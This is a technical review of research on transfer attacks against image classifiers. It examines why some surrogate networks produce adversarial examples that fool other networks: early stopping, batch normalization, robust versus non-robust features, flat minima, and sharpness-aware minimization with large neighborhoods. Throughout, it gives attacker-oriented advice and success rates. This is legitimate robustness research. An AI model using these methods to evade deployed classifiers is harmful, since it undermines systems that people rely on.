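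A network early in training may resemble this classifier. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes networks that first learn an almost linear decision boundary, then more complex ones. This early simplicity could partly explain the high LIGS of early checkpoints. In the run on D_rand, LIGS rose for about 25 epochs while the network was still guessing at random. Benz and colleagues take this to mean that the network was learning robust but nearly useless features, but a network that computes a nearly linear function would produce the same LIGS reading whatever its features.

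LIGS also directly measures input smoothness, since it records how little the loss gradient changes when the image changes. A competing explanation is that smoothness makes a surrogate better regardless of which features it uses. Both explanations predict the fall in LIGS, so the fall isn't evidence for one over the other.

### A training set with conflicting features

To test the order of learning without LIGS, Benz and colleagues built a training set in which robust and non-robust features indicate different classes. They took images from D_R that carried the robust features of class t+1, perturbed them slightly to add the non-robust features of class t, and labeled them t. For example, an image labeled 4 might combine the robust features of class 5 with the non-robust features of class 4. Either kind of feature is enough to predict the training labels.

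The conflict appears on ordinary test images, where the robust and non-robust features both belong to the true class. Given a normal image of class 5, a network that has learned from the robust features will predict 4, and one that has learned from the non-robust features will predict 5. The share of test images that get each prediction shows which features the network relies on. D_det has a similar design but starts from ordinary photographs, which contain non-robust features of their own. Benz and colleagues started from D_R to avoid this, though D_det gave similar results.

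As a ResNet-18 trained on the new set, the share of its predictions that followed the robust features rose quickly in the first few epochs, peaked at around 80%, and then fell sharply. The share that followed the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. This is the clearest evidence for the claimed order, because it comes from the network's predictions and requires no assumption about gradients.

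Benz and colleagues also conclude that the network forgets most of its robust features later in training, but the result does not establish this. Each test image gets only one answer, so the two shares can never add up to more than 100%. The same collapse could occur if the network kept all its robust features and added non-robust ones that outweighed them. This matters to an attacker because robust features that remain in the final network but have little influence on its gradient might still be recoverable, for example with a different attack algorithm. If the network has lost them, the attacker needs an earlier checkpoint.

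The timing may not carry over to normal training either, because the non-robust patterns in this set are adversarial perturbations made with a trained network, and natural non-robust patterns may take more or less time to learn.

### Surrogates without batch normalization

Benz and colleagues argue that networks need batch normalization to learn non-robust features well. When they removed it from the ResNet-18, the network relied on the robust features of the conflicting set rather than the non-robust ones throughout training. On D_rand, where only non-robust features are useful, its accuracy never exceeded the 10% expected from guessing. On normal CIFAR-10 data, adding batch normalization to a ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy from 92.2% to 95.6% but lowered accuracy under a weak PGD attack from 29.2% to 9.2%.

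If robust features transfer better, a surrogate without batch normalization should do better than one with it. Benz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with I-FGSM:

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Average over six targets | Average without the ResNet-50 target | Inception v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with batch normalization | 74.2% | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| Standard training, without batch normalization | 90.3% | 88.7% | 72.1% |
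| Adversarial training, with batch normalization | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.5% |

The six targets include a ResNet-50 that the standard surrogate fools every time, presumably because it is the same network. Leaving it out makes the comparison fairer and raises the gain from 16 points to nearly 20. Removing batch normalization also improved a VGG19 surrogate, from 41.6% to 57.8% on the five targets other than VGG19, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from 71.4% to 89.6%. These gains are larger than the 14 points that Gubri and colleagues later got from early stopping on CIFAR-10, although the attack settings differ. Random input resizing narrows the gap for the ImageNet ResNet-50 to 7 points, but both versions then succeed about 90% of the time or more, which leaves little room for a difference.

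The adversarially trained surrogate in the last row is the most successful of the three, even though it is much more robust than the point at which Springer and colleagues saw transfer start to fall. Their attacks had to produce a chosen wrong class, but here any wrong label counts, so the best amount of robustness may depend on the attacker's goal.

Benz and colleagues also tested more directly whether networks share features. They used the method behind D_R and D_NR to build images from the features of one VGG16, then had other versions of VGG16 classify them. When the features came from the network without normalization, versions with various kinds of normalization recognized the intended class 66% to 79% of the time. For features from the network with batch normalization, the rate was only 46% to 59%. This disadvantage disappeared after adversarial training, when the rate for features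 from the network with batch normalization was 79% to 85%. The view predicts this pattern, since adversarial training removes the brittle features that would otherwise be specific to one network.

Research on image frequencies supports the link between batch normalization and brittle features. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that a network trained with batch normalization made much more use of an image's high-frequency component, the fine detail that looks almost black when shown alone. Non-robust features are widely thought to lie mostly in this component. The article suggests that normalization scales up these very faint signals.

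Removing batch normalization changes the features, but it also keeps LIGS higher throughout training, so the loss is smoother around each image. With a budget of 4/255, the one-step attack FGSM reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 VGG16 to 51.3% with batch normalization and 23.3% without it, even though the network with batch normalization is less robust to PGD. Benz and colleagues explain that FGSM depends on the loss being locally linear, and batch normalization makes it less so. A surrogate without batch normalization might therefore make better adversarial examples because its gradients stay accurate over a longer distance.

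These transfer results also provide little evidence about the order in which networks learn features, because they compare only fully trained networks. If a surrogate without batch normalization relies only on robust features, its transfer should not decline late in training. An epoch-by-epoch comparison could test this.

### Nitin's two training pathways

Nitin (2021), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Robust Features before Non-Robust*, finds that training can follow two pathways, depending on the hyperparameters. On one, the network first learns predictive robust features and some weakly predictive non-robust ones, then learns the strongly predictive non-robust features later. On the other, it never learns the strongly predictive non-robust features and quickly overfits the training data.

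Transfer could therefore decline for different reasons in different training runs. A network on the first pathway is still learning patterns that hold for new images, since non-robust features are real regularities in the data. A network on the second pathway is memorizing its training images, so late-learned non-robust features can't explain any decline in its transfer. Li and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second case, since they attribute the success of their selected checkpoints to less overfitting and more "task-intrinsic knowledge". The accuracy gap they use to rank checkpoints would not detect a network that keeps learning brittle features if those features generalize well.

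Benz and colleagues saw much less dependence on hyperparameters. Most of those they varied (network width and depth, weight decay, initial learning rate and optimizer) had no significant influence on LIGS. A high initial learning rate of 0.5 gave a higher LIGS early in training and a lower one at the end, which would make early stopping more useful if LIGS tracks transfer. Adam ended with a slightly higher LIGS than SGD. This could help explain why Miller and Vosoughi gained little from early stopping with Adam, but the difference in LIGS is small compared with the difference in transfer.

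### Other evidence that robust features come first

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, reach the same order of learning from theory. When a network f is extremely wide and its learning rate is very small, training it becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x; w) · ∇_w f(x′; w)

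Two images are similar under this kernel if a change in the weights affects the network's output on both in the same way. Computing Θ for every pair of training images gives a matrix, and each eigenvector of that matrix defines a feature. Training learns these features at different speeds. After time t, it has learned the following fraction of the feature with eigenvalue λᵢ:

1 − exp(−η · λᵢ · t)

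If one feature's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, the network will have learned 95% of the first feature by the time it has learned 3% of the second. Tsilivis and Kempe measured the robustness of each feature on small tasks, such as telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and found that the robust features overwhelmingly had the largest eigenvalues. A network in this regime must therefore learn the robust features first.

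Ordinary image classifiers are not in this regime, because their limited width and large learning rates make their kernels change substantially during training. Tsilivis and Kempe also report that the features are surprisingly consistent across architectures. This could count against the view, which depends on the late, brittle features differing between networks. However, their illustration compares only the top five features of seven kernels, and the top features are mostly robust, so it doesn't show how widely networks share the brittle ones.

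The most recent support comes from work on natural image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared a ResNet-18's internal responses to clean and corrupted images during training. In the first layers, the responses were most similar early in training and then diverged, especially under severe corruption. In the deeper layers, the similarity did not steadily decline.

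Yang and colleagues then tested whether the early robustness could be kept. They froze the first layers of a ResNet-50 early in a 90-epoch ImageNet run and let the rest continue training. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state later in the run, then training them very slowly, raised it to 43.1%. So the later updates to the first layers reduce robustness to corruption, and the network does not need them to finish learning the task.

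The connection to transfer attacks is indirect, because robustness to corruption only roughly indicates how robust the features are. Benz and colleagues found that networks without normalization were more robust to noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. They suggest that noise mostly damages non-robust features, while fog and contrast changes mostly damage robust ones. Yang and colleagues' freezing experiments support more than one explanation, because keeping the early layers gave the retrained network both a flatter loss surface under perturbation and more stable features.

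## The view that flat minima make better surrogates

Gubri, Cordy, Le Traon and colleagues attribute the late drop in transfer to SGD settling into sharp minima, where a network becomes too specific for its adversarial examples to work well on other networks. In 2022 they proposed a reason flatter surrogates should transfer better. In 2023 they tracked sharpness through training and found that it drops when transfer jumps.

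### Why a wide peak survives a shift

In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues adapt their explanation, the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, from Keskar and colleagues' account of why flat minima do better on new images. In that account, the loss on test images is a slightly shifted copy of the loss on training images. Weights at the bottom of a wide basin still have a low loss after the shift, while weights at the bottom of a narrow basin may not.

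For a transfer attack, the shift is between the surrogate's loss and the target's, and it lies in input space. The attacker also looks for a peak of the loss instead of a minimum. Suppose that at a distance d from the top of a peak of height h and width w, the loss is

loss(d) = h · exp(−d² / 2w²)

The attacker finds the top of the surrogate's peak, where d = 0. If the target's loss is the same function moved by 0.3, the adversarial example is 0.3 away from the top of the target's peak:

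| Peak | Height h | Width w | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Wide | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5.74 |

The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. A loss of 0.11 therefore means that the target still gives the true class a probability of about 90%, while a loss of 5.74 means a probability of 0.3%. An attacker who looked only at the surrogate would have chosen the sharp peak, because the surrogate's loss is higher there.

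With these numbers, the wide peak gives a higher loss on the target than the sharp peak only for shifts above about 0.1, and at a shift of 3 both peaks are useless. Flatness should therefore help most against targets that differ moderately from the surrogate. Early stopping on CIFAR-10 did help more against VGG13 than against a second ResNet-50, but this is weak support, because attacks on the ResNet-50 had less room to improve.

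The hypothesis also assumes that the two losses have roughly the same shape. Gubri and colleagues consider this assumption most reasonable for networks with the same architecture or from the same family, but it is harder to justify for a convolutional surrogate and a vision transformer. They also point out that flatness can't always be good for an attack, because a completely flat loss has no gradient to follow.

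Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, put the argument on a more formal footing. They borrow from learning theory, with the adversarial example in the place of the model and the surrogates in the place of the training data. If "risk" measures how badly the attack is expected to do, their result has the form

target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness penalty + surrogate–target discrepancy

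The last term lets the target come from a different population of models than the surrogates, which the standard theory does not allow. It also weakens the guarantee as the target becomes less like the surrogates, however wide the peak is. Since the result is only an upper limit on the risk, a flatter example has a better guarantee but not necessarily a higher success rate. The formula uses the sharpness of the loss around the altered image, so the theorem supports wide peaks in input space and does not directly concern flat minima in weight space.

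### From flat weights to wide peaks

Gubri and colleagues need a link between the two spaces, because training controls the weights while the hypothesis is about images. Some algebra makes a link plausible. If the first layer of a network multiplies the image x by a matrix W, then changing the image by δ has the same effect as changing the matrix:

W(x + δ) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

A network whose loss barely changes when its weights change should therefore also tolerate some changes to the image. This is not a proof, because flatness describes the average loss over many images under the same change in weights, while the weight change ΔW that imitates the image change δ is different for every image. Researchers also usually measure flatness on clean images, where the loss is low, but the hypothesis requires wide peaks around adversarial examples, where the loss is high.

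The evidence linking flatness to better surrogates comes from *LGV*. Gubri and colleagues started with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, continued training at a high constant learning rate, and saved weights along the way. They estimated the Hessian of each network on 10,000 training images. They also moved the weights a distance of 100 in ten random directions and recorded how much the loss rose. The trace of the Hessian, tr(H), predicts this rise as ρ²·tr(H)/(2m), where ρ = 100 is the distance moved and m ≈ 25.6 million is the number of weights.

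| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise predicted from the trace | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 558 | 16,258 | 3.2 | 6.67 |
| One LGV network | 168 | 4,295 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Mean of the LGV weights | 30 | 1,837 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The prediction is close to the measured value for the mean of the LGV weights, but only half the measured value for the ordinary network. Farther from the ordinary network, the loss must therefore rise faster than the curvature at its center suggests.

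To compare loss peaks in input space, Gubri and colleagues took a plane through three images: an original, an adversarial example made on the LGV networks, and one made on the ordinary network. They averaged the loss over 500 such planes, one per test image. The ordinary network had a high, narrow peak, while the LGV networks had a wide one. On a separately trained ResNet-50 target, the loss contours had the same shape as the LGV networks' but were shifted, as the hypothesis assumes. Other targets and surrogate pairs gave similar results, and surrogates that were flatter in weight space generally had wider peaks.

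These pictures are the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but they cover only two of the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet image. Averaging over 500 images could also hide many for which the target's loss is not a shifted copy. A flat network is also not always a good surrogate. A single LGV network is flatter than the ordinary network it came from but usually transfers worse, so Gubri and colleagues conclude that something besides flatness contributes to LGV's success.

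### Moving the learning-rate decay

The 2023 experiments in *Going Further* started from the observation that the best checkpoints come just after a cut in the learning rate. Gubri and colleagues tested whether this still held when the cut came earlier or later. They trained five ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1, cutting it to 0.01 at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. A sixth surrogate kept the rate at 0.1 throughout.

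Transfer peaked at different epochs depending on when the learning rate was cut, so these surrogates were not at their best after a fixed amount of training. The peaks were similar in height, except for a lower one when the cut came at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial convergence. With a constant learning rate, transfer leveled off and never peaked. The pattern was the same for each target separately.

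So more than 100 epochs of training do little harm to a surrogate as long as the learning rate stays high. This counts against the simplest version of the feature-based view, in which a network steadily picks up brittle features throughout training. Another version is still consistent with the result: large steps may keep the network from learning the most brittle features until the rate drops. Transfer would jump when the rate drops because the network suddenly becomes more accurate, then fall as the brittle features accumulate.

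The best checkpoint for an attacker can come early in training. Cutting the learning rate at epoch 50 gives about as good a surrogate as cutting it at epoch 125, with less than half the computation.

### Sharpness from epoch to epoch

Gubri and colleagues then returned to the standard schedule, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 50 and 100, and estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian after every epoch. They used 1,000 random training images for each estimate and repeated the run three times. Both measures fell abruptly right after each cut, just as transfer jumped. As training continued at the lower rate, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined.

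They explain this with a picture of SGD descending into a valley. Consider a single direction in weight space in which the loss is ½λu², where u is the distance from the valley floor and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u to

(1 − ηλ) · u

With λ = 15 and η = 0.1, the new position is −0.5u, so the step crosses the floor and lands on the opposite wall. With η = 0.01, it is 0.85u, and the weights creep down the same side. Real training adds momentum and the noise of small batches, which keeps the weights bouncing above the floor while the steps are long. According to Gubri and colleagues, training goes through these stages:

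- Before the cut, SGD bounces from one wall of the valley to the other, and transfer stays level.
- Within a few epochs of the cut, SGD descends toward the floor. Sharpness is moderate, and transfer is at its best.
- Later, the short steps let SGD settle into a deep, narrow hole. The loss keeps falling, but what the network has learned becomes too specific to transfer well.

Gubri and colleagues tested the change from bouncing to descending with a diagnostic from Schneider and colleagues. The diagnostic fits a parabola to the loss along each SGD step and computes a number α, which is zero if the step ends at the lowest point, positive if it overshoots, and negative if it stops short. Gubri and colleagues computed α at every fourth step. Its average was significantly lower in the five epochs after the first cut than in the five before it (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), and the second cut had a weaker effect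 in the same direction (p = 0.004).

These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because neighboring steps in one training run are not independent. The tests also show only that α fell after the tenfold cut in step length, which almost any account of training would predict. They do not establish that α was above zero before the cut, as it would be if the typical step overshot the floor. The evidence for the narrow hole is the slow rise in sharpness late in training, and these measurements do not show that the hole makes the network's adversarial examples transfer badly.

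### What else changes at the decay

Sharpness is only one of several things that change when the learning rate drops. Training loss also falls and accuracy rises, and either could help explain the jump in transfer. A surrogate whose weights are still fluctuating may also have noisier gradients than one whose weights have begun to settle.

The fall in sharpness could even be a side effect of the better fit. In a two-class network that gives the true class probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it from 0.09 to about 0.01. The Hessian includes this factor for every training image, so sharpness can fall substantially just because the network has become more confident.

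Transfer declines late in training while clean accuracy is still rising, so a loss of accuracy can't be the cause. Sharpness also rises during those epochs, even though growing confidence would shrink the Hessian. The timing therefore fits the flatness view better after the cut than at the cut, although brittle features or memorized training images could accumulate over the same epochs.

The comparison also mostly shows that sharpness and transfer change direction at the same epochs. If sharpness alone determined transfer, any two checkpoints of equal sharpness would make equally good surrogates, even if one came from before the learning-rate cut and the other from long after it. Comparing such checkpoints would be a stricter test. Gubri and colleagues tracked sharpness only for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their only evidence is that most of the best epochs follow a learning-rate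 cut.

Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, describes attempts to find a different explanation. High learning rates may favor simple functions as well as flat minima, so simplicity could be what makes a surrogate good. Several preliminary experiments went against this idea:

- Surrogates trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights toward zero, transferred significantly worse than standard ones.
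- On CIFAR-10, the strength of weight decay that gave the best transfer was the same one that gave the best clean accuracy.
- Across five families of architectures, the best surrogates were those closest in size to the target, not the smallest ones.

These results make simplicity a less likely explanation, but they don't test flatness itself. Gubri advises later researchers not to take the misalignment hypothesis "for granted", because researchers also dispute whether flatness explains ordinary generalization.

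A stronger test is to change sharpness directly without changing the learning-rate schedule. Gubri and colleagues did this by training surrogates with SAM, and attacks crafted on these surrogates transferred better than attacks crafted on either the early or the final checkpoints of ordinary training.

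## Sharpness-aware minimization with large neighborhoods

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights are moved a distance ρ in the worst direction, whereas ordinary training minimizes only the loss at the weights themselves. Foret and colleagues designed it to make networks more accurate on new images, and it cut the test error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. Gubri and colleagues used it to train surrogates and found that the neighborhood size ρ that suits accuracy is too small for transfer.

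### One step of SAM

SAM replaces the training loss with the highest loss in the neighborhood:

minimize over w: max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v), plus (λ/2)·‖w‖₂²

The last term is weight decay, which ordinary training usually includes too. The rest resembles adversarial training, but applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the image.

Finding the worst displacement exactly would require a long search at every step, so Foret and colleagues treat the loss as linear within the neighborhood. The worst direction is then the gradient, and each step has two parts, both computed on the same batch.

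1. Climb a distance ρ up the gradient: vₖ = ρ · ∇_w L(wₖ) / ‖∇_w L(wₖ)‖₂
2. Compute the gradient at the higher point, go back to wₖ, and step downhill from there: wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η · (∇_w L(wₖ + vₖ) + λwₖ)

The second formula ignores that vₖ depends on wₖ. When Foret and colleagues included the missing terms in an early experiment, the results got worse. A SAM step needs two gradient computations where SGD needs one, so training takes about twice as much computation.

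The loss L = ½(100a² + b²), which is steep in a and flat in b, shows the effect. Suppose training is at a = 0.1, b = 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. The gradient is (10, 1), so SAM's ascent step is almost entirely along a.

| Method | Point where the gradient is computed | Gradient | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (0.10, 1.00) | (10, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.99) |
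| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | (0.15, 1.00) | (15, 1.00) | (−0.05, 0.99) |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | (0.40, 1.03) | (40, 1.03) | (−0.30, 0.99) |

All three make the same progress in the flat direction. In the steep direction, SGD lands exactly on the valley floor, while SAM with ρ = 0.3 overshoots and ends up three times as far from the floor as it began. Further steps at this learning rate would keep moving SAM from one side of the valley to the other, so SAM with a large ρ can't settle in a valley this narrow, although SGD can.

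A distance of 0.3 in a network with more than 25 million weights changes each weight by only about 0.00006 if spread evenly, but it can raise the loss sharply in a steep direction. The ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 measured in *LGV* had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 558. If that curvature held over the whole distance, moving 0.05 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by about 0.7, and moving 0.3 would raise it by 25. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. The curvature can't hold that far, but the comparison shows how much stricter the flatness requirement is with a large ρ. Near a minimum the penalty grows with ρ², so a neighborhood six times as wide penalizes the same curvature 36 times as heavily.

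### Variants of SAM

Gubri and colleagues also trained surrogates with several modified versions of SAM.

- ASAM (adaptive SAM) scales the neighborhood to the size of the weights, so that large weights may move farther than small ones. Its ρ is on a different scale, about ten times larger.
- GSAM also reduces the gap between the loss at w and the loss at the higher point, using the part of the ordinary gradient that is at right angles to SAM's gradient.
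- AGSAM combines ASAM and GSAM.
- LookSAM computes the climb only once every five steps and reuses it in between, which saves most of the extra computation.
- WASAM averages the weights that SAM visits, as SWA does for SGD.

LookSAM was unstable early in training, so Gubri and colleagues ran full SAM for the first three epochs before switching to it.

### Choosing ρ for transfer

The theory behind SAM does not say how large ρ should be. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability and under some technical conditions,

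loss on new data ≤ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) + h(‖w‖₂²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. Raising ρ makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best value has to come from experiment. The bound also concerns new images given to the same network, while a transfer attack depends on how a different network responds. Foret and colleagues tried six values between 0.01 and 0.5, judged them by accuracy on held-out images, and recommended 0.05 as a default.

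Gubri and colleagues started with this default. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained with SAM fooled the ten targets 77.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.7% for the early-stopped surrogate, 60.5% for SWA and 56.6% for full SGD training. On ImageNet, where they used a ResNet-18 for this comparison, SAM reached 18.7%, compared with 14.5% for early stopping, 15.2% for SWA and 13.3% for full SGD training. The variants also beat all three alternatives on both datasets.

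They then tuned ρ for transfer on CIFAR-10. As with the choice of checkpoint, they judged each value by attacks on separate validation networks. The best ρ was larger than the usual one for every variant:

| Method | Usual ρ | Best ρ for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| GSAM | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| LookSAM | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| ASAM | 0.5 | 3 |
| AGSAM | 0.5 | 4 |

The paper gives inconsistent neighborhood sizes for plain SAM, 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in its list of training settings. Both are several times the default but within the range that Foret and colleagues had already searched. Neighborhoods this large are unusual because smaller ones give better accuracy.

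Gubri and colleagues mark the large-neighborhood versions with an "l", as in l-SAM. A larger ρ made little difference to LookSAM in the tuning experiments. They suspect that such a large perturbation has to be recomputed at every step, because one computed a few steps earlier may no longer increase the loss.

The ImageNet experiments used the ρ values tuned on CIFAR-10. A gain on ImageNet is therefore good evidence that large neighborhoods help more generally, though a ρ tuned on ImageNet might do better.

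### How l-SAM compares with other ways of training a surrogate

The main comparison uses ResNet-50 surrogates, ten targets per dataset and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Training compute is the number of gradient computations relative to a full SGD run.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet success | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, fully trained | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 | 1 |
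| SGD, early stopping | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 | 8 |
| l-SAM | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 | 2 |
| l-AGSAM | 53.1% | 85.7% | 2 | 2 |
| l-LookSAM | 34.9% | 77.5% | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The extra computation is needed only once, during training, because all of these methods produce a single network that is no slower to attack than any other. SGD probably wouldn't catch up if it had the same amount of computation, since its transfer gets worse late in training. For an attacker who can't double the training computation, l-LookSAM gets more than half of l-SAM's improvement on ImageNet with less than a quarter more computation than SGD.

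l-SAM does more than prevent the surrogate from getting worse late in training. If it did only that, it could do no better than the checkpoint from the best SGD epoch, but on ImageNet it does more than twice as well. Early stopping closes 14 points of the 29-point gap between full SGD training and l-SAM on CIFAR-10, but only 2 of 31 on ImageNet.

Gubri and colleagues explain this with earlier findings that SAM and SGD end up in different basins of the loss, and that changing ρ also changes the basin. SWA stays in the basin that SGD reached. On this account, some basins contain better surrogates than others, and no checkpoint from a worse basin can match them.

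With l-SAM, transfer also peaks at the end of training, so the attacker does not have to find the right epoch. l-SAM uses the same data, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs as SGD, so the feature-based view can explain this only if SAM also keeps the network from relying on the brittle features that SGD learns late.

### Slight adversarial training

The closest competitor is slight adversarial training, which Springer and colleagues used to make surrogates a little more robust. For the ImageNet comparison, Gubri and colleagues used a network that Springer and colleagues had trained on images with perturbations of length (L2 norm) at most 0.1, found in three gradient steps. For CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues trained their own network with a limit of 0.025 and seven steps. Each update needs one gradient per attack step and one more for the weights, for a total of 4 on ImageNet and 8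 on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet at 4/255, slight adversarial training and l-SAM have similar average success rates, but their results differ by target. l-SAM does better against the four ResNet-type targets and VGG19, while slight adversarial training does better against DenseNet-201, the two Inception networks and the two vision transformers. Slight adversarial training succeeds 40.8% of the time against Inception v3, compared with 20.5% for l-SAM. The corresponding rates are 17.4% and 4.0% for ViT-B/16, and 16.8% and 8.2% for Swin-S.

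l-SAM thus tends to win against relatives of the surrogate and to lose against less similar networks. The surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis would lead one to expect something like this, because a wide peak helps only while the target's loss is a moderately shifted copy of the surrogate's. VGG19 is an exception, since it is not a close relative of a ResNet-50.

The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tested the same two kinds of training independently, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Their surrogates were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and each dataset had four convolutional targets. They used a ρ of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNette. Averaging the two studies' results over their targets gives these success rates:

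| Study and dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (nine targets) | 2/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | 47.5% |
| | 4/255 | 57.4% | 63.7% | 86.3% |
| | 8/255 | 84.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet (ten targets) | 2/255 | 7.3% | 17.9% | 25.2% |
| | 4/255 | 17.7% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| | 8/255 | 35.4% | 76.6% | 69.0% |
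| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| | 8/255 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 97.1% |
| | 16/255 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, ImageNette | 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| | 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 52.1% |
| | 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 86.2% |

Both studies found that SAM is better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at every budget. On the larger ImageNet images, SAM is ahead at the smallest budget and adversarial training is ahead at the largest. The studies agree even though they used different training schedules, targets and values of ρ.

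One possible explanation, from the feature-based view, is that attacks on an adversarially trained surrogate mostly aim at robust features, which a small budget can weaken without reversing. This would also explain why slight adversarial training did worse than no special training with a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Another possibility is that adversarial training makes the loss smoother around each image, so the surrogate's gradients remain useful over a longer distance.

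The comparison is not entirely even, because Gubri and colleagues tuned ρ for attacks in which any wrong label counts but took the strength of adversarial training from Springer and colleagues, whose attacks aimed for a particular wrong class. Stronger adversarial training, like that of Benz and colleagues, might have done better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because adversarially trained networks tend to lie in flatter regions of weight space than ordinary ones.

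### The cost in accuracy

A ρ large enough for the best transfer can make the surrogate a worse classifier. These are the accuracies on unaltered test images for the surrogates that Gubri and colleagues trained:

| Training | ResNet-18 on ImageNet, usual ρ | ResNet-18 on ImageNet, large ρ | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, usual ρ | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, large ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 70.3% | 67.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
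| GSAM | 70.3% | 68.8% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| ASAM | 70.2% | 68.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| AGSAM | 70.1% | 67.8% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

SGD reaches 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 94.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every SAM variant is more accurate than SGD when ρ has its usual value and less accurate than SGD when ρ is large. The ResNet-50 surrogate's ImageNet accuracy also falls, from 75.7% with SGD to 74.5% with l-SAM. On CIFAR-10, the large ρ does not clearly reduce accuracy. Plain l-SAM is about as accurate as SGD, and the two adaptive variants are slightly more accurate with the large ρ than with the usual one, although these differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

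This does not hurt an attacker, who uses the surrogate only to produce adversarial examples. On ImageNet, going from the usual ρ to the large one improves transfer while accuracy falls below that of SGD. That part of the gain therefore can't come from the surrogate learning the task better and so resembling a well-trained target more closely. Strong regularization does not always have the same effect, since heavier weight decay does not improve the ResNet-50 surrogate.

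People who publish networks trained with SAM usually want accuracy, so they choose a small ρ. An attacker who downloads one of these networks will probably get only part of the benefit that SAM can provide for transfer attacks.

### Independent tests and vision transformers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm the basic result and extend it to a different learning-rate schedule. Gubri and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 surrogates with abrupt learning-rate cuts, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly over 200 epochs. SAM still raised the average success rate at 4/255 by about 21 points. SAM can therefore help when an attacker has no abrupt learning-rate cut to use as a signal for when to stop training.

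They also tested targeted attacks, in which the target must choose a particular wrong class. With the same budget on CIFAR-10, SAM raised the average success rate from 21.6% to 38.5%. On ImageNette, they fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet network with SAM for 50 epochs, which raised success at 8/255 from 27.1% to 52.1%. Combining SAM with a penalty on the surrogate's input gradients improved most of these results further.

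Zhang, Hu and colleagues report success rates for only one ρ on each of two datasets, so they do not test the claim that transfer needs a larger neighborhood than accuracy does. Both values are above the default of 0.05 but below the 0.3 that Gubri and colleagues preferred. Their SAM surrogates were more accurate than ordinary ones on both datasets, so a substantial gain in transfer does not require giving up accuracy.

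The vision transformer comparison used publicly available networks trained with and without SAM. The attack had a large perturbation budget of 16/255 and targeted six convolutional networks, some of them adversarially trained.

| Surrogate | Accuracy on clean images | Average success, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2% | 60.6% |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7% | 39.3% |
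| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7% | 55.0% |

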